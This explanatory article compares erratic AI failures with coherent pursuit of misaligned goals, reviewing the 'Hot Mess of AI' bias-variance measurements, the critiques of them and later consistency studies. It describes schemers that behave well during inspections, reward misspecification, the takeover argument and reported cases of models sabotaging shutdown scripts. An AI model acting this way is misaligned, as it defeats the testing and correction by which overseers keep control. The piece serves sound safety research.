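# Incoherent AI failures and coherent misaligned goals: how the risks differ

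## What are the two kinds of failure being compared?

AI risk researchers distinguish two broad ways an AI system can fail and cause harm. In one, the system works steadily towards a goal that nobody meant it to have. In the other, it acts erratically, and its actions serve no goal. People disagree about which will matter more as AI systems become more capable. The answer affects what developers and governments should prepare for, because precautions against a capable opponent differ from precautions against accidents.

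*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that tries to run a nuclear power plant properly, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. If the same system were restarted from the same point, it might monitor the reactor all night, or neglect it for a quite different reason. Another hypothetical system, trained by the plant's owner to sell as much electricity as possible, puts off maintenance, widens the limits at which the alarms sound, and finds a reason against every shutdown. If restarted, it would do much the same again, perhaps by another route. This plant may melt down too, and an investigator would need the logs, and ideally several reruns, to tell which failure had happened, because the wreckage alone would not show it.

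The distracted operator is an example of incoherent failure, which is harmful or wrong behaviour that serves no stable goal and tends to change when someone reruns the task. The electricity seller is an example of coherent misaligned pursuit, which is sustained, organised action towards a goal that the developers or users did not intend.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post from March 2026, suggests two ways an AI agent might drift off course. The agent may read a safety warning early on and then lose track of it as thousands of words of later work crowd it out. Or it may never look for the hazard, even though a single query would have revealed it. The post also describes a third failure, in which the agent has all the relevant information in view and still chooses wrongly. To test the first explanation, its author proposes repeating the warning just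 before the decision and seeing whether the agent's behaviour improves. The post reports no results from that test, so the account remains a hypothesis, supported by its author's experience with coding agents.

### Agents, instances and chance

In this literature, an agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or opening valves, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Many current agents are built around a large language model, which produces text one fragment at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this sampling randomness, the same model can act differently when given the same instructions twice. In a long task, an early pick can matter a good deal because everything the model does afterwards builds on it.

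Operators can also run many copies of a model at once, called instances. All instances share the same trained weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's probabilities. A goal that training has put into the weights is therefore present in every instance, though circumstances may bring it out in only some of them. But an unlucky draw in one control room gives no reason to expect the same draw in the next.

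The meaning of "misalignment" varies more. Hägele and colleagues describe misalignment risk as the concern that an AI will pursue, with superhuman competence, a goal other than the one its creators intended. Under that definition, only steady pursuit of a goal counts as misalignment. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher and co-author of that paper, has elsewhere used the word more broadly to include agents with no consistent goal. Official and company documents tend to treat the two kinds of failure separately. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has separate categories for misalignment and mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" as separate kinds of malfunction. These pairs correspond closely, though not exactly, to incoherent failure and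 coherent misaligned pursuit.

### The classic argument, and the assumption in it

Most of the worry about coherent misaligned pursuit descends from an argument that Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out before looking for holes in it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It has three steps:

1. If people build AI systems with superhuman abilities, those systems will probably be goal-directed, partly because goal-directed systems are useful and so worth paying for.
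2. Their goals will probably be bad ones by human standards, because nobody knows how to specify human values precisely or how to make sure that training instils the goal it was meant to instil.
3. Systems with such goals and such abilities could take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

The usual argument that a bad goal would lead to a struggle for control is that control helps with almost any goal. Grace gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy them both, but the two are still rivals if each project needs energy and energy is limited. Similarly, if the plant operator wants to sell electricity, it has a reason to stop people from switching off the reactor, and then a reason to gain influence over whoever might order a shutdown. Hellrigel-Holderbaum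 and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, are among the philosophers who defend the conclusion that misaligned agents of general human-level intelligence would pose catastrophic risks.

The argument needs a strong notion of goal-directedness. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines the term as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The word "consistently" is important because, as her later essay points out, a system can tend to bring something about in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. She calls such systems pseudo-agents. For example, a house-tidying robot built from a vast number of fixed reflexes might keep a house very tidy but never try to buy the house next door. Perfect consistency is computationally out of reach, so every real system, including a human, is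 a pseudo-agent to some degree. This offers little reassurance, since Grace also thinks humans already resemble consistent goal-pursuers closely enough to be alarming. The three steps leave open the important question of how consistently a system must pursue its goals before it becomes dangerous.

Sohl-Dickstein challenged the same point in a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. The classic argument, he wrote, assumes that a superintelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning more consistent in pursuing a well-defined goal than any human or human institution. He doubted this because humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly undermine their own goals. When language models misbehave, they rarely seem to be pursuing a different goal, and a small change in wording or a new random sample often changes what they do. Complex systems are also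 harder to hold to one purpose than simple ones. Based on these observations and a small survey of researchers' impressions, he proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He therefore thought incoherent misalignment was more likely. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a summary of his post, reports that he expected risks closer to industrial accidents or misinformation than to a single AI taking over.

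This claim is only about what is likely. Sohl-Dickstein, the leading proponent of the accident picture, does not treat incoherence as a guarantee of safety. He suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the entity applies coherently. To use invented numbers, a system with capability 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with capability 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effective capability of 30. The second system is much less coherent but also much more able to get its way. According to the same summary, he later remarked that humans losing control of a collection of hot messes seemed worryingly plausible.

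### Four meanings of "coherence"

Part of the quarrel over *The Hot Mess of AI* arose because people meant different things by its central word. After a critique called *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors replied that "coherence" had been a confusing label, and distinguished three properties of which the paper had studied only one. The older debate about goals adds another. That makes four:

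- fit to a single goal, or how well one fixed goal explains everything the system does;
- consistency across runs, or whether the system makes the same error each time someone repeats the task (this is what the paper studied, by splitting error into a steady part, bias, and a varying part, variance);
- consistency within a run, or whether the errors in one continuous attempt are related to each other;
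- reliability, or how few errors the system makes in the first place.

A system can have any of these and lack others. Suppose the plant's controller has broken and reports "all normal" whatever the gauges show. It makes the same error on every run and has no goal. The critique uses a broken model like this as an objection, along with a rock. One of the paper's authors accepted the point about the broken model, and answered that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies a training objective. Suppose instead that the controller misreads a Celsius gauge as Fahrenheit, and gets every later decision of the shift wrong for that reason. Its errors within the shift are consistent with one another, but on the next run it may read the gauge correctly. A third controller might fail on one shift in ten thousand, and never twice in the same way. It would be very reliable, but its failures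 would be inconsistent across runs.

A system can also pursue a single goal without doing the same thing every time. A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* observed that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A poker player who bluffs unpredictably is still trying to win money in every hand. Conversely, consistent behaviour doesn't show that a system is pursuing a goal. A thermostat appears to pursue 20 degrees coherently, but a reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that this kind of simple stimulus and response resembles goal pursuit only in a narrow range of situations. How coherent a system seems, in the single-goal sense, therefore depends on how many different situations the observer has tried.

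It is hard to classify a controller that picks up a different wrong goal in each run and pursues it competently until the run ends. Its behaviour is inconsistent across runs, but within each run it coherently pursues a misaligned goal, and it is as dangerous to a nearby plant as a controller with the same wrong goal every time. Another LessWrong commenter doubted that such a system could stay coherent within a run, because an agent that loses track of its state easily enough to adopt a new goal each time would probably also lose track halfway through a task and flail. The doubt is fair but not decisive, since an agent could write its goal into a file at the start of the job and reread it.

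Some errors fit neither definition. A pupil who always forgets to carry the one makes the same mistake every time, but nobody would say he is aiming for wrong answers. The LessWrong critique distinguishes lack of ability from lack of propensity: a system may consistently go wrong because it cannot do better, or because it tends towards something else. Reruns alone do not show which is the cause. To show that a consistent error serves a goal, an observer would want to see the system adapt, for instance by finding a new way to keep the turbines running after an engineer has blocked the old one.

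### Open and concealed pursuit

An AI can coherently pursue a misaligned goal without deceiving anyone. One example from the LessWrong discussion is an agent that learned to travel to the right in a two-dimensional platform game instead of pursuing a coin. It pursued the wrong goal competently and in plain view. The electricity-selling controller may act just as openly, recording each maintenance delay in a log that anyone can read. It is doing what its training rewarded, but the reward was wrong. This is called reward misspecification, which means training a system on an objective that differs from what its developers want. Hägele and colleagues say explicitly that reward misspecification remains a problem even if their accident picture is right.

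In strategic concealment, the system behaves well when it believes it is being observed, so that it can pursue another goal later. Grace describes the worry as a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals so that its makers will set it free. In the plant, the controller would keep generous safety margins during the week of the inspection and cut them the week after. This requires more than open pursuit: a goal that extends beyond the inspection, some way of telling inspections from ordinary weeks, and enough self-control to behave well in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. That ability meets one of these requirements, but it is not by itself evidence that a model has a hidden goal.

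The LessWrong critique complained that *The Hot Mess of AI* all but assumes away deceptive schemers. One of the paper's authors disagreed, arguing that the framework covers schemers because they reliably bring about an outcome their developers don't want, which makes their failures consistent. In a separate exchange with a commenter, the critic wrote that a schemer would look friendly, and incoherent in its errors, for as long as anyone was measuring it. The two seem to be talking about different periods of time. A successful schemer is consistent over its whole lifetime, as the author says, but during the test it would make only unintended mistakes, and those could vary as much as any other model's. The critic has the stronger argument on the practical question, because developers have to decide about deployment based on what the test recorded. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they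 used tasks with well-defined targets and that extracting hidden goals remains an open problem.

### What a risk profile contains

The risk profile of each kind of failure includes how often it happens, how much harm it does, whether failures occur together, and how well people can predict, detect and correct them. The more common kind is therefore not necessarily the greater risk.

The expected harm from each kind of failure is its frequency multiplied by the average damage per failure. If, for illustration, incoherent failures are a thousand times as common as coherent ones and each does a millionth of the damage, coherent failures account for about 99.9% of the expected harm. If each incoherent failure does a tenth of the damage instead, incoherent failures account for about 99%. Sohl-Dickstein's thesis is mainly about frequency, while much of the classic argument is about damage per failure,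 so defenders of the classic argument could accept much of his thesis and still worry about takeover.

Many instances of an AI system may run at once, so it matters whether they fail together. If each of a thousand plant controllers fails at random, independently of the others, on one day in a thousand, operators should expect about one failure a day and would hardly ever see ten. A goal in the controllers' shared weights, however, could lead all thousand to act alike. Erratic systems can also fail together, for example when the same confusing input reaches all of them.

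Prediction, detection and correction are ways people can deal with a failure before or after it happens. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because standard safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. That expectation depends on people being able to detect and correct mistakes, so it is less reliable when operators skip the testing or cannot undo what the system has done.

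## How is the incoherence of AI errors measured, and what did the tests find?

The first test of the hot mess theory relied on human judgement. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists whom he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, which came to 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One of the five had also compiled the list of organisms.)

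Hägele and colleagues restate the design in an appendix, including the wording of the coherence question. Raters judged how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", and how free it was of self-undermining behaviour. Coherence here means fit to a single goal. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters what he expected to find, and each rater judged only one of the two qualities, so nobody could build a relation between them into a ranking.

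The entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. This was true among living creatures, among organisations and among machine-learning models. The raters also thought machine-learning models were far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they interpreted the question differently. He also noted that a clever entity might look incoherent only because people cannot follow its reasons. A crow might be as single-minded as a sea anemone, but an observer understands fewer of the crow's actions. He called the survey a pilot. It had 11 raters with similar backgrounds, and it didn't provide a way to measure the coherence of a particular AI system. But Sohl-Dickstein had noted that his theory could be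 restated as a claim about bias and variance, and in January 2026 he and his co-authors published measurements based on that idea.

### Bias, variance and a four-option question

When statisticians split error into bias and variance, they usually imagine training the model many times over and ask how much the results differ. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and give it the same task at least 30 times. Then they calculate:

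- error = bias² + variance
- error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the option the model picks and a 0 for each of the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). An answer's squared error is then 0 if the model picks A and 2 otherwise. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and its average answer.

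Take a model that picks A half the time and otherwise scatters its answers evenly over B, C and D. Its average answer is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Bias² is (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)², or 1/3. The model is wrong half the time at a cost of 2, so its average error is 1, and the remaining 2/3 must be variance. Its error incoherence is therefore 2/3. The same sums for some other patterns of answering give:

| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
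|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, otherwise always B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| All four options equally often | 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise always B | 1/5 | 1/50 | 9/50 | 0.9 |

Two models that are right half the time can thus get different scores, depending on whether each model repeats the same wrong answer. Pure guessing scores only 0.5, because the average of many guesses is far from the right answer. A model that makes the same mistake once in ten runs scores 0.9, because its average answer is nearly right and each mistake differs from that average. So a high score doesn't mean that a model is often wrong, or that its mistakes differ from one another.

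For a set of questions, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Questions that the model always gets right therefore don't affect the result, and those with the largest errors affect it most.

The paper's main multiple-choice results use logarithms instead of squares to measure error. The researchers asked the leading commercial models to state a probability for each option, so that the models could express uncertainty. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right option, so confident mistakes increase the error greatly. Bias measures how far the average forecast (a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1) is from the right answer, and variance measures how far the individual forecasts are from that average. The squared-error version showed the same broad patterns.

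For programming tasks, the researchers record which automated tests each attempt passes and compare that record with a perfect one. If a task has four tests and an agent always fails the same one, its error is 1/4, all of it is bias, and its error incoherence is 0. If the agent instead fails one test per attempt, each of the four equally often, its error is still 1/4, but it passes each test three times in four, so bias² is 1/16 and error incoherence is 0.75.

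The researchers checked the model o3-mini and found that 30 runs per question were enough for a stable average over many questions, though they may not be enough for a single question. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples placed before it, so the measured variance includes sensitivity to the examples as well as sampling randomness.

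### Longer reasoning and more actions

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested models that were then at or near the frontier: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 family. All of these models can reason, meaning they write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers measured the length of this reasoning in tokens, which are fragments of text.

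The first test used GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each model, the researchers sorted the questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error incoherence for each group. Incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model. The slope differed between model families, but within Qwen3 the curves were nearly the same for all model sizes, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly.

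The pattern was similar on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported bug in real software. Each attempt was limited to 250 messages or one hour. The more actions a task took, the more of the agents' error came from variance. Incoherence rose most steeply for o3-mini, which started lowest, and more gently for o4-mini, which started higher. Counting tokens instead of actions gave similar results.

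These calculations assume that the answer keys and tests are correct, and there is now reason to doubt this for SWE-bench Verified. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* that OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026, after its audit of 138 of the problems found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. If a test rejects a correct repair, a good agent fails it every time, and the calculation counts that failure as bias. Such faults would make the agents' errors look more consistent than they are, but they don't obviously explain why incoherence would rise with the number of actions.

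Difficulty is a more serious complication, because models reason for longer and are less accurate on harder questions. A comparison between questions therefore cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. More generally, the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion, according to the LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*. But Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same question with each other. They split the runs of each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, and the runs of each programming task at the median number of actions. Accuracy differed little between the two halves, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the longer runs. This is the most informative of the length experiments, because the question and the model stay the same and the success rate barely changes.

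This still does not show that length causes the inconsistency, because inconsistency may instead make runs longer. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failed attempts by a programming agent on SWE-bench Verified. It uses "coherence collapse" for two kinds of failure: the agent thrashes about in confusion, or it writes a nearly correct repair and then spoils it. Such collapses made up 21.7% of failures in the shortest quarter of the runs and 63.7% in the longest. The increase came from thrashing, and the analysis suggests that thrashing probably made those runs longer. Agents spoiled a good repair in about a tenth of failures, whatever the length of the run. These failures concern consistency within a run, not across runs, but the same doubt about cause and effect applies.

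There is also some direct evidence that longer reasoning does not in itself make errors more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues tested this on GPQA by varying the reasoning budget that commercial models let users set, from low to high for the OpenAI models and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy, and in every model except Sonnet 4 they also slightly reduced error incoherence. However, this reduction was much smaller than the gap in incoherence between the naturally short and naturally long runs.

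The researchers suggest that a larger budget gives a model more room to backtrack and correct itself, much as averaging several answers reduces variance. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote the word "Wait" in its reasoning. The frequency had no clear relation to error incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, more frequent use went with more incoherence. They did not test a mechanism. More generally, they expect random departures to build up over a long run unless something corrects them, which fits the results but would need its own experiment.

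### Answers to safety questions

The tests above don't address what a model would do about its own survival or goals. To get closer to that, Hägele and colleagues used the human-written subset of Model-Written Evals, a set of questions about advanced AI risk. The questions cover, for example, whether a model would resist being disconnected or accept a change to its training objective. In the multiple-choice version, each question has one answer that the question writers labelled as aligned, and any steady preference for the other answer counts as bias.

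The researchers again took 30 samples per question and found that errors were more incoherent where the reasoning was longer, highlighting the questions about survival instinct. The evidence is weaker here than on the science questions, because the results were noisier and the plots leave out question sets with no noticeable trend. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run when answering a question about disconnection. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it is weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

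They also removed the answer options and let the models reply freely. Free replies have no exact target, so bias is undefined. The researchers used a text-embedding model, which turns each reply into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and measured how far the 30 replies to a question spread out. The spread generally grew with the length of the reasoning, with a few exceptions, and this time the plots cover every question set. But the spread measures only variance, and without a value for bias, variance's share of the error can't be calculated. Two replies may also differ a good deal in content while both are harmless.

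In both versions, the models only said what they would do. A model could answer such questions erratically and still act consistently when given tools and a task, or the reverse.

### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested the hot mess theory on models of different sizes, using the number of parameters, or weights, as an imperfect stand-in for intelligence. Qwen3 suited the test because its models share an architecture but vary in size, up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models 5,700 questions from MMLU and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy was lower in the groups with longer reasoning, so they treated reasoning length as a sign of difficulty.

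Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers describe this upward trend as noisy.

A model can improve and become less coherent at the same time if its bias² falls proportionally faster than its variance. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions. Variance fell about as readily as bias on easy questions but much more slowly on the hardest ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a smaller model has 8 units of bias² and 2 of variance, while a larger one has 2 and 1. The larger model is more reliable, with less variance as well as less bias, and its total error is 3 instead of 10. But its error incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 0.33 instead of 0.2.

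The researchers repeated the exercise on GPQA and with two other model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest questions, error incoherence again tended to rise with model size, except for Llama 3 on MMLU. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are not reasoning models, and the researchers had to prompt them to work step by step. Some of the models' answers were unreadable, and the researchers treated these as giving every option equal probability, which affected the GPQA results. In a further analysis of Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error incoherence much better than model size did.

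The cleanest result on model size comes from an artificial task. The researchers wrote a program that moves toward the lowest point of a function shaped like a long, narrow valley, taking downhill steps of fixed length. The function is f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b), where x is the current position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the valley's shape. The researchers recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each. They then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the digits of the next step from the current position. The transformers had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

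After training, each network had to walk on its own for 2,048 steps from 4,096 different starting points. Bias measures how far the networks' final positions were from the lowest point on average, and variance measures how widely those positions were spread. Larger networks did better on both, but bias fell much faster as size increased, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Error incoherence also rose with the number of steps for networks of all sizes. It levelled off sooner in the smaller networks because they got stuck when they could no longer follow the path. The researchers conclude that the networks learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

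"Variance" has a slightly different meaning in this experiment, where it refers to the spread of results across different starting points. The networks always chose their most probable next digit, so a rerun from the same starting point would end in the same place. Larger networks had less of a shared error in one direction, which is relevant to the theory, but the experiment does not show them behaving differently when the same task is repeated. The networks are also very small by the standards of language models, and their training examples all pointed towards the correct goal.

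Hägele and colleagues call the finding about long tasks their most robust and describe the relation between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent. Their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations also says that the effect of scale depends on the task and the experiment. Among the models they tested, errors were less consistent when models reasoned longer or took more actions. The evidence on size supports the claim that larger models do not reliably make more consistent errors, which is a weaker claim than the original theory.

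### Measurements on 2026 models

No replication of these tests on 2026 models appears to have been published. This gap matters because companies have replaced Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini with much more capable systems. Several research groups have measured related kinds of consistency in newer models, but they did not divide the error into bias and variance.

Newer agents still vary from run to run. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave seven models 100 difficult programming tasks, scoring five runs per task and giving partial credit for incomplete solutions. The standard deviation of a model's scores on the same task averaged 7.3 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks, but on all five runs for only 15. For Opus 5.5, the numbers were 47 and 9.

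How much results vary between runs depends heavily on the agent and the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 50 tasks and found that results varied on 18% of them for the steadiest agent and 46% for the least steady. On a set of 87 tasks, the least steady agent passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time, though its score on the typical task barely changed. Detecting small differences between models also takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a one-point improvement took about 36 runs.

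*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen considerably. One component of its reliability score is outcome consistency, defined as (2p − 1)² for an agent that succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task. Outcome consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because it depends only on the success rate, it can't show whether the failures resemble each other.

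Scores can vary considerably between runs even when that variation accounts for less than half of the error. The averages that Vrdoljak and colleagues published can be used to calculate a rough upper limit on its share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of five scores cannot exceed about 0.55, so the average variance is at most 0.55 times the average standard deviation. For Opus 5.5, this gives an average variance of at most 0.075. Its average score was 0.673, so its average squared bias is at least (1 − 0.673)², or 0.107. Variance is therefore at most about 41% of its squared error, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 23% for Astra. On these tasks, which the researchers selected for their difficulty, bias contributes more than variance to the error in the scores. But two runs can earn the same score while failing different checks, so a calculation that followed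 each check separately, as Hägele and colleagues do, might give a higher share for variance.

Two studies outside programming go further and attribute most errors to stable mistakes. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications, with two versions of the documents for every question. Google's Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of the errors come from false beliefs rather than chance.

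That conclusion does not follow from the ratio alone, because some questions may be harder than others. Suppose a model gets a tenth of the questions wrong half the time and each of the rest wrong once in a hundred, with every error independent. Its ratio would be about 12 without any false belief. Running each question repeatedly gives better evidence. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), a study of how well models predict the effects of public policies, posed each case ten times. Taking the most common of the ten answers raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%. If the wrong answers had been random slips on cases the models usually got right, voting should have removed more of them.

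The closest thing to a controlled experiment on reasoning and consistency found that reasoning made errors more consistent, in contrast to the length finding. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, without changing their weights. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question on five benchmarks and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on the hardest part of GPQA, the probability rose from 0.61 to 0.74. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which changed the set of questions they got wrong, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on questions the models had trouble with in both modes. All nine comparisons with enough data showed the same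 effect.

Althoubi's result is compatible with the length finding, partly because the measures differ. Althoubi compares wrong answers only with other wrong answers, whereas variance also counts switches between right and wrong answers. If a model is right nine times in ten and otherwise always picks B, its wrong answers always match, yet its error incoherence is 0.9. Hägele and colleagues also compare long reasoning with shorter reasoning, while Althoubi compares reasoning with no reasoning. A model's errors could become more alike when it starts to reason and less alike on the runs where it reasons for longer. Checking this would require calculating both measures on the same runs.

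## Do the tests show that advanced AI will fail incoherently?

The tests show only that variance made up more of the 2025 models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues went further and predicted that advanced AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In February 2026 a LessWrong user criticized that inference in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, and some of the paper's authors replied. The critic is right that the prediction doesn't follow from the tests, though some of the objections are weaker than others.

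### A technical term with an everyday meaning

In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused and gets in its own way. In the paper, incoherence meant variance divided by error. The critic complained that the paper shifted between the two meanings, so that a result about a ratio read like a result about confused machines. The complaint reminded one commenter of a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity*, about researchers who name software after something in the human mind and then publish their experiments on the software as facts about the mind.

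The authors largely conceded this. The author who called the label confusing also admitted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had put together much more hastily than the paper. The revised post uses the label "error incoherence", and Hägele and colleagues now call their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". However, they kept the abstract's prediction about industrial accidents.

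Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested something closer to the everyday meaning. They point out that even a perfectly coherent agent may vary its answers if the question is ambiguous or it has no preference. They cite Schlatter and colleagues (2026) as an example of ambiguity, where reasoning models often sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) showed that this resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Graham and colleagues also cite a possible case of indifference, in experiments that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save. When Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it every time.

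Graham and his co-authors tried to rule out both explanations by writing 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They sampled 20 answers to each question and had another model sort them into positions, no two of which a single agent could sincerely hold at once. The commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only 1.06 positions per question.

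This result casts doubt on the survival questions in the earlier tests, where Sonnet 4 had to choose between two options about being disconnected and kept switching. A model with no settled preference would also switch, without being confused. But Graham and colleagues chose questions on which contradictions are hard to excuse, and they say a low score does not guarantee that a model is coherent. Their models also answered with little or no reasoning and performed no long tasks, so the experiment does not test the finding about length.

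### A share is not an amount

The critic's best-known example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which gives it an error incoherence above 0.999. The critic asked whether anyone should feel reassured that this model will not coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better position to be in. He argued that if such a model pursued a goal it was not trained to pursue, the goal would not be consistent across instances or over time. He allowed that things could still go wrong, and made an exception for models that developers had directly trained towards a bad goal.

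Neither of them asked what behaviour would produce these numbers. Suppose we score a run 1 if the model commits a particular harmful act and 0 otherwise. A model that commits the act once in a thousand runs has an average score of 0.001, so its bias² is 0.000001 and its variance is 0.000999. These are almost exactly the critic's figures (if we read "bias" as bias²), yet this model does the same harmful thing every time it fails. The figures are therefore compatible with a consistent goal that the model rarely acts on, and Sohl-Dickstein's reassurance does not follow from them.

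Error incoherence can also rise while the amount of coherent misbehaviour stays the same. Suppose a steady wrong goal contributes 0.01 of bias² on every task, while ordinary slips contribute a variance of 0.01 on easy tasks and 0.09 on hard ones. Error incoherence then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as tasks get harder, even though the model pursues its wrong goal as much as before. The main finding is still not trivial, although one commenter thought it was, because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. A model might misunderstand a hard question in the same way every time, and its extra mistakes would then be bias. The researchers also compared long and short runs of the same question, which kept the difficulty fixed.

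Confusing shares with amounts also makes the dispute about larger models look worse than it is. The critic wrote that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that Gemma 3's errors became more coherent on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three settings showed a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. But those two settings were the survey of people's impressions and the artificial optimisation task, while the evidence from real language models was mixed.

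Graham and colleagues report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the paper's own raw data, with larger models more consistent. This need not contradict the original measurements, in which variance fell as models grew but could still make up a growing share of the error. For someone deciding whether to trust a larger model with a power plant, the fall in variance is at least as relevant as its share of the error.

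### Errors of ability and errors of motive

A model that gets a chemistry question wrong presumably did not intend to. The critic made the same objection to the artificial valley task. The smaller networks missed the bottom because they could not follow the path, and nothing suggests that they were heading for another target. The critic therefore thought the rapid fall in bias as the networks grew provided approximately no evidence about superintelligent systems.

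Sohl-Dickstein said he was confused by the critic's use of "propensity" for the second kind of error, because a lack of ability can also give a model a tendency to act in a certain way. He wondered whether the critic meant intention. His question about the wording is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. Bias caused by inability should shrink as models improve, but bias caused by a wrong goal may not, since a better model would pursue that goal more effectively.

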